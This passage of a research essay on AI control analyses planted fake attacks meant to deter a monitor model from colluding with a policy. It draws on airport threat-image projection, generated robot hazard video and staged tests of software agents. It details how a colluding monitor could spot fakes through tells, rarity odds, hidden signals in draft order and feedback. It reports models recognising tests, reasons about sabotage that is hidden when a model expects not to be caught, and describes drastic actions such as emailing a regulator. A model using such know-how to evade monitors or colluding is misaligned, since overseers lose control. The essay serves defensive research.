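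The developer could then paraphrase the translated steps like any other text. The translation would also drop whatever the map doesn't capture, whether hidden signals or real evidence. Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that neither written reasoning nor probes for concepts we have words for can ever be completely reliable, because the model doesn't compute in language. He recommends safeguards that track where a model's output goes and keep it from influencing parts of a computer system that the developer has specified in advance. These safeguards don't rely on a monitor that could collude with the model.

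#### Running states

Recurrent and state-space models keep a state of fixed size and update it with each token, instead of storing a separate entry for every token. A developer can't delete one sentence from this state because the model has already mixed it with everything else. The only clean way to redact the sentence is to remove it from the text and run the model again from that point.

A state's fixed size limits how much it can hold, but the limit is far too high to prevent collusion. Kuratov and colleagues found that Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model, could reproduce 512 tokens from a single input vector, about as many as a transformer of similar size could. They did not test the running state, so it is still unknown how much information one such model could pass to another through its state.

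Planted attacks face the same difficulty here as they do with caches. A copy of the model could recompute a running state from the text before it.

#### Revising a whole text at once

A diffusion language model starts with a text that is mostly blank or noisy and improves all of it over several rounds. A monitor that sees only the finished text gets the same kind of input as it would from any other language model.

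The drafts, however, give the model a new way to send hidden messages. Suppose a model fills in ten words one at a time and can choose the order. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible orders, so the order alone can carry up to 21.8 bits, even if the finished sentence is ordinary. Paraphrasing the sentence doesn't remove the message if the monitor has seen the drafts. The developer should withhold the drafts from the monitor unless they contain evidence that the finished text lacks.

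Fakes may be easier to make for these models, because many of them can keep part of a text fixed and fill in the rest. A developer could write one harmful line and let the policy write the rest of the program in its own style. The drafts would still reveal the fake, because the harmful line would be there from the first round.

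## Fake weapons in airport X-ray images

Since the 1990s, airports have inserted fake guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' luggage that they show their security screeners. They therefore have decades of experience with planting attacks in images rather than text.

In *threat image projection*, software merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag during screening. A screener who notices the weapon presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was fake. A message also appears when the screener misses a fake (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). Airports typically add fakes to the images of 1 to 4% of bags (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*).

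People tend to overlook things they rarely see, and real weapons are very rare. The fakes keep screeners in practice and show how well they do the job. Airports record each screener's *hit rate*, the share of fakes they report. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a similar American rule with monthly checks.

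### Merging two images

An X-ray image records how much radiation passes through an object. If a bag lets through half the rays at some point and a gun lets through a tenth, the two together let through a twentieth. Software can therefore combine the two images by multiplying them point by point, as *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) describes for scans of freight. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2019) describes a program that makes fake images to train automatic detectors. The program rotates the weapon by a random angle, finds a position where it lies entirely inside the bag, and blends it in.

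Everything in the image except the fake weapon is real. For an AI monitor, the equivalent would be one harmful line inserted into a program that the policy wrote. The bag may also contain a real weapon, so the screener has to examine it again without the fake. A developer would likewise need the monitor to judge the original program.

Some airports instead use complete images of bags with weapons in them, which staff can check for flaws beforehand. This works only where screeners can't see the actual bag, since they could notice that it doesn't match the image. A monitor that reads only records also can't compare them with what actually happened, so a developer could use either method.

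### Two kinds of tell

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 fakes that the airport's own scanners had produced. At least 12 screeners rated each image on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a flaw as present if its average rating rounded to 5 or more.

| Share of fakes with the flaw | All fakes | In bags | On loose items in trays |
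|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon in an unlikely position, such as piercing another object | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Weapon badly aligned with the objects around it | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Either of these artefacts | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Implausible scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| At least one artefact or an implausible scenario | 34% | 8% | 65% |

The artefacts come from a flawed merge. For example, a bomb might pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or tilt at 45 degrees while everything around it lies flat. Even a flawless image can show an implausible scenario, which is one that no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where any screener would see it.

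Both kinds of tell were much rarer in bags, because a weapon can fit in many places in a bag without looking wrong. The contents overlap, and an X-ray image often doesn't show which object is on top. In a tray, a few objects lie in the open, so a weapon that overlaps a shoe seems to pierce it. An attacker would also be unlikely to leave a weapon in a tray.

Better image processing can fix a fake weapon that is badly merged into the X-ray image of a bag, but not one placed where no sensible smuggler would hide it. Likewise, a theft that a developer plants in a program may match the policy's coding style perfectly and still be one that no capable policy would attempt, for instance because it is in the first lines of a file that people always read.

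Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the fakes in bags. They would still put some in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking for weapons there.

### The arithmetic of imperfect fakes

Suppose again that a monitor sees 99 planted attacks for every real one, and that real attacks never show a tell. If a share *t* of the planted attacks have a tell, then 99 × (1 − *t*) of them look clean. The chance that a clean-looking item is real is

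1 / (1 + 99 × (1 − *t*)).

The tells raise the odds by a factor of 1/(1 − *t*), which is log₂(1/(1 − *t*)) bits. By comparison, 6.6 bits of hidden signal would bring the monitor to even odds.

| Planted attacks with a tell | Chance that an item without one is real | Equivalent in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 8% (fakes in bags) | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| 34% (all fakes) | 1.5% | 0.6 |
| 65% (fakes in trays) | 2.8% | 1.5 |
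| 90% | 9.2% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 50% | 6.6 |

Scattered tells therefore weaken deterrence very little. If 34% of the fakes have tells, a monitor colluding to let the one real attack through would also have to pass about 65 clean-looking fakes, and the developer would notice. But tells add to any hidden signal. If 65% of the fakes have tells, 5.1 bits of signal are enough to give the monitor even odds of picking out the real attack.

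Assuming that real attacks never show a tell makes the monitor's task as easy as possible. Some screeners told Riz à Porta and colleagues that very large weapons looked strange in an image, even though real machine guns are that large. If some real attacks also look odd, the absence of a tell is weaker evidence that an attack is real.

A feature found only in real attacks is far more dangerous. Suppose half of all real attacks have a feature that appears in only one in a thousand planted attacks. An item with that feature then has an 83% chance of being real. If no planted attack has the feature, the monitor can be certain that an item with it is real, and adding more fakes of the same kind doesn't help.

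When some American airports installed new scanners between 2009 and 2012, the software that projects fake weapons wasn't compatible with them, and officials switched it off for an extended period. GAO criticised the resulting gaps in the data, but the shutdown would also have accidentally weakened deterrence, because a disloyal screener who knew about it could have been sure that any weapon on those screens was not a projected image.

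### A tell that helps only a colluder

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether the artefacts make fakes easier to find. They showed the same 600 images to 83 other screeners in a simulated search, mixed with images of bags without weapons. Screeners found badly aligned weapons an estimated 6.5 percentage points more often. Weapons that seemed to pierce other objects were no easier to find. If the software aligned every weapon well, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

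The researchers suggest that an object at an odd angle draws a screener's attention before the screener knows what it is. But the screener can see that a bomb pierces a shoe only after recognising the two as separate objects, and by then has probably found the weapon.

That is reassuring for airports, but not for a developer worried about collusion. A colluding monitor has already found the attack and only needs to determine whether it is fake. A bomb that passes through a shoe is clearly fake, even though this visual flaw doesn't help an honest screener find anything. An unchanged hit rate for an honest monitor therefore doesn't show that such a flaw is harmless.

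The 34% figure also doesn't measure how well a colluder could pick out fakes. The screeners in the 2022 study knew that every image contained a fake. They had spent an hour learning about possible flaws and could press a button to draw a red frame around the weapon. They would probably notice fewer fakes in real work. An AI monitor might notice more, since it could detect traces in the pixels that no person consciously sees. Screeners also rarely see a real bomb, so they may not know when a fake one has the wrong colour.

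A better test would mix real and fake weapons. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned one for the US aviation authority, comparing how well screeners detect real weapons, projected weapons and weapons in ready-made images. But that test would measure how easy the weapons are to find, while a test relevant to collusion would require screeners to say which weapons are fake.

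Screeners don't want to help smugglers, so none of these studies measured whether fake weapons deter collusion. Screeners also learn after each alarm whether the weapon was fake, because they need that feedback for practice. A colluding monitor with a memory could use the same feedback to learn what fakes look like. The developer can withhold it, but must also be careful about training the monitor on its past results, since those could teach it the same thing.

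### Fakes in three dimensions

Many airports are installing computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce a three-dimensional image. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2026), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, reports a simulator study with 51 hold-baggage screeners. Those who could rotate the image and view it in slices detected bombs better than those who saw two fixed views. The same controls probably make a flawed merge easier to spot, because a screener can check from another angle whether a bomb lies beside a shoe or passes through it.

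Early attempts to put fakes into CT images failed because the flaws were obvious. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, 2020) describes a program that searches a bag for empty space or soft contents, such as clothes, where a fake weapon could go. It tries many positions and angles, giving priority to low positions so that the weapon doesn't seem to float. It then adds the dark and bright streaks that metal causes across a CT image, because a metal weapon without matching streaks would stand out as fake.

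The researchers inspected 100 of the results and rated 92 as good, 6 as medium and 2 as bad. Medium meant that finding the flaw took more than two minutes of careful inspection. If all eight flawed images count as having a tell, an image without a tell has only a 1.1% chance of being real in the example above. But the researchers knew that the images were fake and didn't compare them with real weapons. An AI monitor may also easily spot a flaw that takes a person two minutes to find.

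Checking the fakes automatically was harder than making them. Wang and colleagues gave each image a quality score from 0 to 100, which averaged 83 for good images and 46 for bad ones. The scores varied so much within each group that a cut-off strict enough to reject the bad images would also reject some good ones. In 2025, Riz à Porta and colleagues still listed scanners that produce several views or three-dimensional images as a subject for further research.

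### Do hit rates predict real detection?

Buser and colleagues compared screeners' hit rates for fakes with their results in *covert tests*, in which testers try to smuggle real prohibited items through security. The data covered four years at one European airport and included 1,199,838 fakes and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who caught more fakes also caught more real items. A screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation above average had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, or about an 85% chance instead of the average 79%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

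This shows that fakes can measure skill, at least among honest people. An honest screener uses the same skill on fakes and on real weapons, so screeners who find more fakes should also find more real weapons. A colluding monitor would break that link by deliberately reporting the fakes and letting the real attacks through.

Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. Buser and colleagues suspect that some fakes are unrealistically easy to spot. A colluding monitor would produce the same gap, so a developer who saw one couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether the fakes were too easy or the monitor was colluding.

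The hit rate for fakes also rose over the four years. The screeners may have become better at the job, or they may have learned to recognise the fakes. The average screener saw a fake about 1,650 times, and each of the airport's two image libraries held only about 250 different objects. The airport replaced at least a tenth of these every year. A weapon that a screener remembers from last month is almost certainly a fake. An AI monitor without memory can't recognise repeats like this, but it could if earlier planted attacks had ended up in its training data.

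### Tells outside the image

In a covert test, the weapon is physically in the bag, so the X-ray image has no flaws from merging in a fake one, but screeners may recognise the person carrying the bag. In 2015 a contractor repeated covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 American airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, according to GAO, and officials suspected the local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. One smaller airport used new employees, members of the National Guard and FBI staff.

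Projected fakes seem to avoid this problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners before their 2022 study, and none had noticed a delay, a noise from the computer or any other sign outside the image that a weapon was fake. Attacks planted for an AI monitor could have such signs, for instance if they all arrived at night or lacked the log entry that real actions leave.

GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* describes changes the American authorities made to their procedures in 2016 and 2017. Airports now have to vary the day and time of tests and may not recruit testers from the airport under test. Teams from headquarters also run some of the same tests separately, and officials compare the detection rates. A developer could similarly have a second team plant the same kinds of attacks, but make and deliver them differently. If the monitor caught many more of one team's attacks than the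 other's, it might be recognising that team's attacks as fakes.

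## Simulated hazards for robots

To fake a dangerous robot, a developer needs video in which everything the robot touches responds believably, whereas an airport can fake a weapon with a still image. *Video models* can now generate such footage from a starting picture and a description of what happens next. Researchers use them to test robot policies, so the hazards in their studies are staged situations, but the same software could produce planted attacks for a monitor.

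The older alternative is a physics simulator, which calculates how objects move. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that such simulators rely on simplifying assumptions and struggle with soft objects such as cloth. A developer also has to build every object beforehand, whereas with a video model they can add one by describing it in a sentence.

### Adding a hazard to a photograph

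In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested policies for a two-armed tabletop robot in four steps:

1. An image editor adds a hazard to a photograph from the robot's overhead camera.
2. A version of the video model Veo 2 generates matching pictures for the robot's other three cameras.
3. The policy receives all four pictures and chooses its next movements.
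4. Another version of Veo 2, trained on robot recordings, generates what the cameras would show if the robot made those movements.

The last two steps repeat until the video is eight seconds long.

In one test, the policy had to close a laptop with a pair of scissors on it. It closed the lid without moving the scissors, which could have broken the screen. The policy did the same when the team set up the scene with real props. The team presents this as an example, so we can't use it to estimate how often a hazard found in simulation fails to occur in reality.

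The team also compared simulated and real performance on five harmless tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. They tested eight versions of the policy and ran more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions mostly in the right order, but success rates were lower in simulation than in the real trials.

In some trials, the team changed the scene by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. It then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect the policy least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86.

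### What the correlations measure

That correlation is based on only four pairs of numbers, one for each kind of change. With so few pairs, unrelated numbers would show a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) reported a correlation of 0.989 in *RoboWorld*. They let eight policies from RoboArena, a public ranking based on trials with real robots, act in generated video that started from RoboArena pictures.

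| | Gemini policies in Veo | RoboWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real results | 0.86 | 0.989 |
| Numbers compared | One policy's success rates under four scene changes | Average scores of eight policies |
| Length of each clip | 8 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Who scored the clips | People | GPT-4o |
| Real results | Trials in rebuilt scenes | Scores from the existing ranking |

Neither figure is the share of clips that were correct. A correlation also doesn't measure the overall success rate. If four policies succeed in 80, 60, 40 and 20% of real trials and in 40, 30, 20 and 10% of simulated ones, the correlation is 1, even though each simulated rate is half the real one.

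Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting pictures so that the robots appeared to be in spacecraft, mine tunnels and other extreme places. The scores from these scenes still had a correlation of 0.970 with the same ranking from ordinary surroundings. The new scenery therefore hardly changed the order of the policies in simulation, but this result can't show how they would perform in a real mine.

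### Can a model tell generated video from real video?

The policies in both studies had no incentive to behave differently in a simulation. The Gemini policies, for example, learned by imitating people who steered the robots remotely, and that training did not reward them for behaving well during a test.

Suppose a policy closes laptops on scissors only when it takes the scene to be real. In generated video, it would move the scissors first, and the developer would conclude that the policy was safe. The correlations measured on other policies would still be high. Similarly, a monitor that recognised generated attacks could report all of them and still let a real attack through.

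Neither study tested whether a model could tell the difference. The closest evidence comes from Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025). In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, they trained policies to push a T-shaped block, using a mixture of real recordings and physics simulations. They then trained a small classifier to tell from a policy's internal activity whether the scene was simulated. Using the activity just after the policy had processed its camera images, the classifier was right 100% of the time for all four policies tested. Using the activity at the last stage before the policy chose its movement, it was right 74 to 93% of the time.

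The policies kept this information because objects moved differently in the simulator than in the real world, so the same push didn't work equally well in both. In a companion experiment with two simulators, Wei and colleagues removed the visual differences but left the physical ones, and the policies performed worse. Adding an input that identified the simulator restored their performance.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, repeated the classifier test on three more difficult tasks, including hanging up a mug. The classifier was about 100% accurate in every setting, even when distinguishing two simulations that looked similar and differed mainly in the weight, friction and size of the objects.

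These results don't carry over directly to generated video, because they come from physics simulators. The policies had also trained on both real and simulated scenes, so learning to tell them apart was useful. A policy trained only on real recordings might not separate the two as clearly.

The Gemini team physically rebuilt its edited scenes, so it has generated and real video of nearly the same events, which is good material for a direct test. It could train a classifier to tell the two kinds of video apart from a policy's or monitor's internal activity on some of the scenes, then test it on the rest. A successful classifier would show that the model's internal activity contains this information, though not that the model uses it.

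People are a poor substitute for such a test. Nakajima (2026) surveyed 9,341 people in six countries for *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*. When the videos had no labels, participants recognised 36.5% of generated robot videos as artificial and 74.8% of real ones as real. They were only 1.18 times as likely to call a real video real as to call a generated one real, so that judgment provides just 0.24 bits of evidence.

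Generated robot videos that look real to people can still fail when a program translates them into robot commands. In *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people to tell real robot videos from generated ones. They also used a program trained only on real robot recordings to translate generated videos into commands for a real robot. Videos from the commercial model Hailuo were among the best at fooling people, but the robot completed its task in only 2.5% of attempts when following them. The best result, 41%, came from a video model trained on robot data. The failures suggest that convincing videos often contain movements that don't match how a real robot works, although the program was not designed to detect fakes.

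Other researchers have built systems that look for such faults. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) describes a detector that uses motion, lighting, textures and physics to judge whether a video of any kind is real. *RoboProbe* (2026) uses a model to estimate the probability that an object in a generated robot video appears from nowhere or turns into two.

However, general-purpose models may miss a lot. Jeon and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. In *RoboTrustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5.4 rate generated robot videos. GPT-5.4 was more lenient than the people and agreed with them less on fine physical details. A developer would now choose a newer model than either of these as a monitor.

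### Which actions are hardest to fake

The most obvious weakness is in simulating contact. Jeon and colleagues found that scenes were typically stable until the robot touched an object, which might then fall apart or change shape. In one of the Gemini team's videos, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Small objects were particularly difficult. Many hazards involve cutting, crushing or hitting, so these faults tend to appear at the moment a monitor has to judge.

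Li and colleagues prompted seven video models with ordinary robot tasks and harmful ones, such as breaking things or attacking someone. The table gives human ratings from 0 to 1, averaged across the seven models.

| Rating | Ordinary tasks | Harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Handled object keeps its identity and shape | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Realism | 0.48 | 0.35 |

Videos of harmful actions were as clear as videos of ordinary ones, but they looked less realistic for all seven models. The ratings cover only 10 ordinary and 20 harmful instructions, and some raters may have given a video a lower score because robots seldom attack people.

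The robot itself can also look wrong in generated video. According to *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), robot arms are more likely to become distorted than human hands. A developer should start the video with the arm in view, since the model may generate an arm that is too thick or bent if the first frame doesn't show one.

Liquids are difficult for physics simulators to model. A video model can generate a spill without calculating how the liquid moves, but the size of the puddle may not match the amount of water missing from the glass.

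Long sequences are hard to simulate because each new stretch of video builds on frames that already contain errors. The Gemini team described consistent video of a minute or more from several cameras as a future goal. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the best model scored only 17 out of 100 for planning long tasks. A developer could hardly simulate a robot that loosens a shelf in the morning and lets it fall on someone in the afternoon.

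People are hard to simulate realistically because they react. The Gemini team found another hazard in simulation and reproduced it with props. Someone told the robot, "Quick, grab the red block!", and its gripper touched a human hand near the block. The video model received the starting picture and the robot's planned positions, so it had to generate the person's movements itself. If real people usually pull back and the generated hand stays still, the monitor could use that difference to recognize a simulation.

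### Staging the scene with harmless props

A developer can avoid the faults of generated video by filming a real robot with harmless props, such as a rubber knife, a dummy hand or a bleach bottle filled with water. The contact and the liquid are then real, and the scene can last all day. A policy that behaves well because it recognises generated images would also lose that cue.

Props can reveal that a scene is staged. A rubber knife bends, a dummy doesn't flinch, and a monitor that has seen the same dummy hand in training will recognize it. Some hazards, such as fire, also have no harmless version. A robot's response to an orange lamp standing in for a fire is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real one.

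In a planted attack, the robot also has to misbehave on cue. A person could steer it remotely, but human control may leave traces in the movement. Viewers in Nakajima's study were right only 52% of the time when they judged whether a person was steering a robot, but a model with information about how the policy normally moves might do much better. The developer could instead tell a copy of the policy to perform the harmful action, if the copy will follow the instruction.

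Generating video takes far less time than staging scenes with a robot. Jeon and colleagues needed about 100 hours on a single graphics processor for 4,186 clips, so 99 clips would take less than two and a half hours. If staging a scene takes ten minutes, 99 scenes would take more than 16 hours. Mixing the two saves time, but if the monitor recognises all the generated clips, only the staged ones still deter it from colluding.

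### Planted attacks for a monitor of robot video

Nobody appears to have used generated or staged robot video to test whether a monitor would cover for a policy. The closest work the Gemini team cites is ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that includes videos and tests whether models understand physical danger. A model could do well on it and still let a partner's bad actions through.

A monitor needs only a finished recording, so a developer can generate many versions and discard the bad ones. *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (2026) describes an automatic score for visual anomalies. The clips with few anomalies gave success rates closest to those of real robots. *RoboGaze* (2026) describes a system of vision-language models that finds 30 kinds of fault and reports when each occurs. Of the generated clips it selected for training robots, 80% were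 suitable, compared with 71% for another method.

Discarding flawed clips can give the monitor a new way to distinguish real videos from fakes. If the developer throws out every video in which an object deforms on contact, few of the remaining fakes may show a collision up close. A monitor that sees a close-up collision could then infer that the video is real.

Some video models will show harm when asked, which is useful to a developer who needs fake attacks. When Li and colleagues asked for damage to the robot's surroundings, nine of ten videos from Kling 2.6 and five of ten from Veo 3.1 Fast received the lowest possible score for avoiding unsafe behaviour. They count this as a safety failure, but if the models refused, the developer would have to find a way around the refusals.

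Many monitors would also receive the robot's own measurements, which have to agree with the video. The Gemini team's method starts from the robot's planned positions, so the developer has a movement log to go with the video. But the collision never happened, so the developer would have to invent the force readings too. If the video is made from a written instruction, there is no movement log either.

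The developer could make real and generated footage more alike by passing both through the same video model's encoder and decoder. This might hide differences in the pixels, but it could also blur small details that an honest monitor needs. It would not hide errors in what the footage shows, such as a second cup appearing from nowhere.

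## Staged tests for software agents

Situations are easier to stage for a software agent than for a robot, because the agent sees only text, files and screens, and another language model can write most of those. A robot needs believable video or a room full of props. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has one model (the *auditor*) play the user and make up the result of every command while the model under test tries to do the job. The auditor might give a coding agent a test that no honest change to the code can make pass, to see whether the agent rewrites the test.

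However, models often notice that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A policy that behaves well whenever it notices a test can pass every staged situation and still misbehave in real use. It also won't attack during a test it recognizes, so the developer gets no genuine attacks from it to copy as planted attacks.

### What developers report about their models

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, regularly describe this problem. In September 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well once it noticed a test. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features that respond to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases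 misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so noticing tests explained only part of its good results.

Outside testers had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model showed strong evaluation awareness. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

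OpenAI's models also show signs of evaluation awareness. Apollo found such signs in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names evaluation awareness as a limit on its alignment results. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to passages from OpenAI's system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

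The 13% and the 41.1% come from different tests, so they can't be compared. OpenAI distinguishes a model that only reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it from one that acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the result. It looks for both in the model's written reasoning. Such counts are a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Transformer, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal recognition of tests influenced some of its behaviour even when the model didn't mention it.

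### The realism win rate

Researchers can also measure whether a model can tell tests from real work when asked. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) give a language model judge pairs of records. They tell the judge that one record in each pair comes from a test and the other from real use, and ask it to rank the two by realism. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test record as more realistic.

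The target is 50%, the rate at which a judge guessing at random would mistake the test for the real case. At 5%, the judge spots the test in 19 of 20 pairs. A rate far above 50% also misses the target, because a judge that is wrong in 80% of pairs can detect a difference and would be right in 80% if it reversed its answers.

The target also assumes that the real records are comparable with the tests. If the real records are all routine coding sessions, the judge may pick the more dramatic record as the test. Even a genuine session can then score below 50%, so it helps to score some genuine sessions the same way and use their rate as the baseline.

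Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness*, found that judges were more likely to pick a test as the more realistic of a pair when it came second. Changing the order moved the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and by 7 to 9 points when Claude Opus 4.5 was. Showing every pair in both orders balances out this effect.

A second problem, which balancing does not fix, is that a good win rate in pairs may overstate how convincing a test is, because a policy at work faces one situation at a time. Menon also had the judges score each record by itself, from 0 to 10, and no test scored higher on average than any real record. Going by those scores, the tests should never have won a paired comparison, but they won 28 to 45% of them with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4 to 7% with Opus 4.5. The comparison covered only ten tests and ten real conversations. Single scores can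 also be wrong, as Kissane and colleagues found when Sonnet 4.5 confidently labeled some genuine sessions as tests.

### Suspicious surroundings and suspicious tasks

An agent can recognize a test from its environment, such as command output that makes no sense or a user who doesn't talk like a real user. It can also recognize one from the task, if the request or the opportunity it finds is implausible. Airport screeners could likewise spot a fake gun in an X-ray image because it was badly merged or because it lay where no smuggler would put it.

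Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, started from real sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model summarised the task in each session, and an auditor then staged the same tasks from scratch, using a close imitation of Claude Code's instructions and tools. Because the tasks were the same, a judge could tell the staged sessions from the real ones only by the environment.

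Three Claude models acted as judges. Most did slightly worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the test in 62% of pairs, a win rate of 38% for the test. Imitating Claude Code had evidently removed most of the clues in the environment that these models could find.

All three judges found records of the institute's actual safety tests more test-like than the staff's sessions, and they often cited the high stakes in their explanations. In these tests, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had a chance to sabotage safety research, such as work on making a successor less inclined to preserve itself. Unprompted, the Opus 4.5 preview raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

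Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by these models or by GPT-5. But they point out that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, and a test that looks like a test can't reveal such sabotage.

A realistic environment does little to make a suspicious task convincing. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and program code. In five scenarios built around impossible programming tests, this raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Judges objected much less often that a record was "too clean", but slightly more often that tool results were inconsistent, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% with the same materials. Rewriting the scenario to be more plausible raised it to 15.0%,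 and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

Some of this suspicion arises regardless of how well a test is staged. Sonnet 4.5 also ranked genuine conversations in which users had asked for something harmful as less realistic than routine ones. Rarity alone can justify such suspicion. Suppose an agent finds a real chance to copy its own weights to an outside server once in ten million sessions, and the developer stages such a chance once in ten thousand. Before the agent examines any details, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that any such chance is staged. The agent would need about 10 bits of evidence from the environment to bring the odds to even.

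Planted attacks deter a monitor from colluding because it suspects that any attack could be a test. The same kind of suspicion gives the policy a reason to behave, even when an opportunity is real. Souly and colleagues make the related point that if the same tasks come up in real use, they will arouse the same suspicion there, so the test remains representative. But the test then measures only how the policy acts when it suspects a test, and can't show what it would do if something, such as a real payment going through, convinced it that the opportunity was genuine.

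### More computation and real software

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) tests two ways of making staged situations more convincing. The first, *critique refinement*, uses more computation for everything the auditor does. In the main version, the auditor writes four drafts of each message or tool result. Each draft goes through two rounds in which a copy of the model under test criticises it and the auditor revises it. Copies of the same model then pick the version that looks most like real use.

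The second method, DISH, puts the model inside the actual agent software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so that its instructions, tool definitions and system reminders match those in real use. A program intercepts the traffic between the software and the model, so the auditor still controls what the model sees.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios and DISH on 24 coding scenarios, 12 of which were rewordings of the other 12. The judge was always a copy of the model under test.

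| Model under test | Win rate in all scenarios, standard / with critique refinement | Win rate in coding scenarios, standard / with DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% / 26% | 9% / 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% / 7% | 2% / 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% / 6% | 0.1% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% / 23% | 1% / 3% |

Combining the two methods gave the best results in coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5 reached only 9%. With DISH alone, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant.

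Suspicious tasks explain part of the remaining gap, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also restaged 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message. With either method alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below a 20% win rate. The UK institute had staged ordinary tasks and reached win rates of at least 38% with older models as judges. The two studies staged their tasks differently, but newer models are probably also better at spotting the same signs of staging.

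Critique refinement changed what the tests found by making the staged situations less blunt and more gradual, though they sometimes drifted from their purpose. In the standard tests, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator when it found documented wrongdoing and had nobody to turn to. The refined tests no longer created that situation, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally instead. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the refined tests, more often going along with harm that the auditor had placed inside routine work. A developer who uses only crude tests might therefore miss harmful behaviour that comes up in ordinary work while worrying about behaviour that rarely does.

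Critique refinement also lets copies of the model under test influence its test by choosing among drafts. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that this could allow collusion, which they did not explore. They saw no sign of it and expect that developers could detect it in current models. But a choice among four drafts can carry 2 bits, so the copies could send up to 60 bits over a 30-turn audit, when a single agreed pattern might be enough to tell the model under test to behave.

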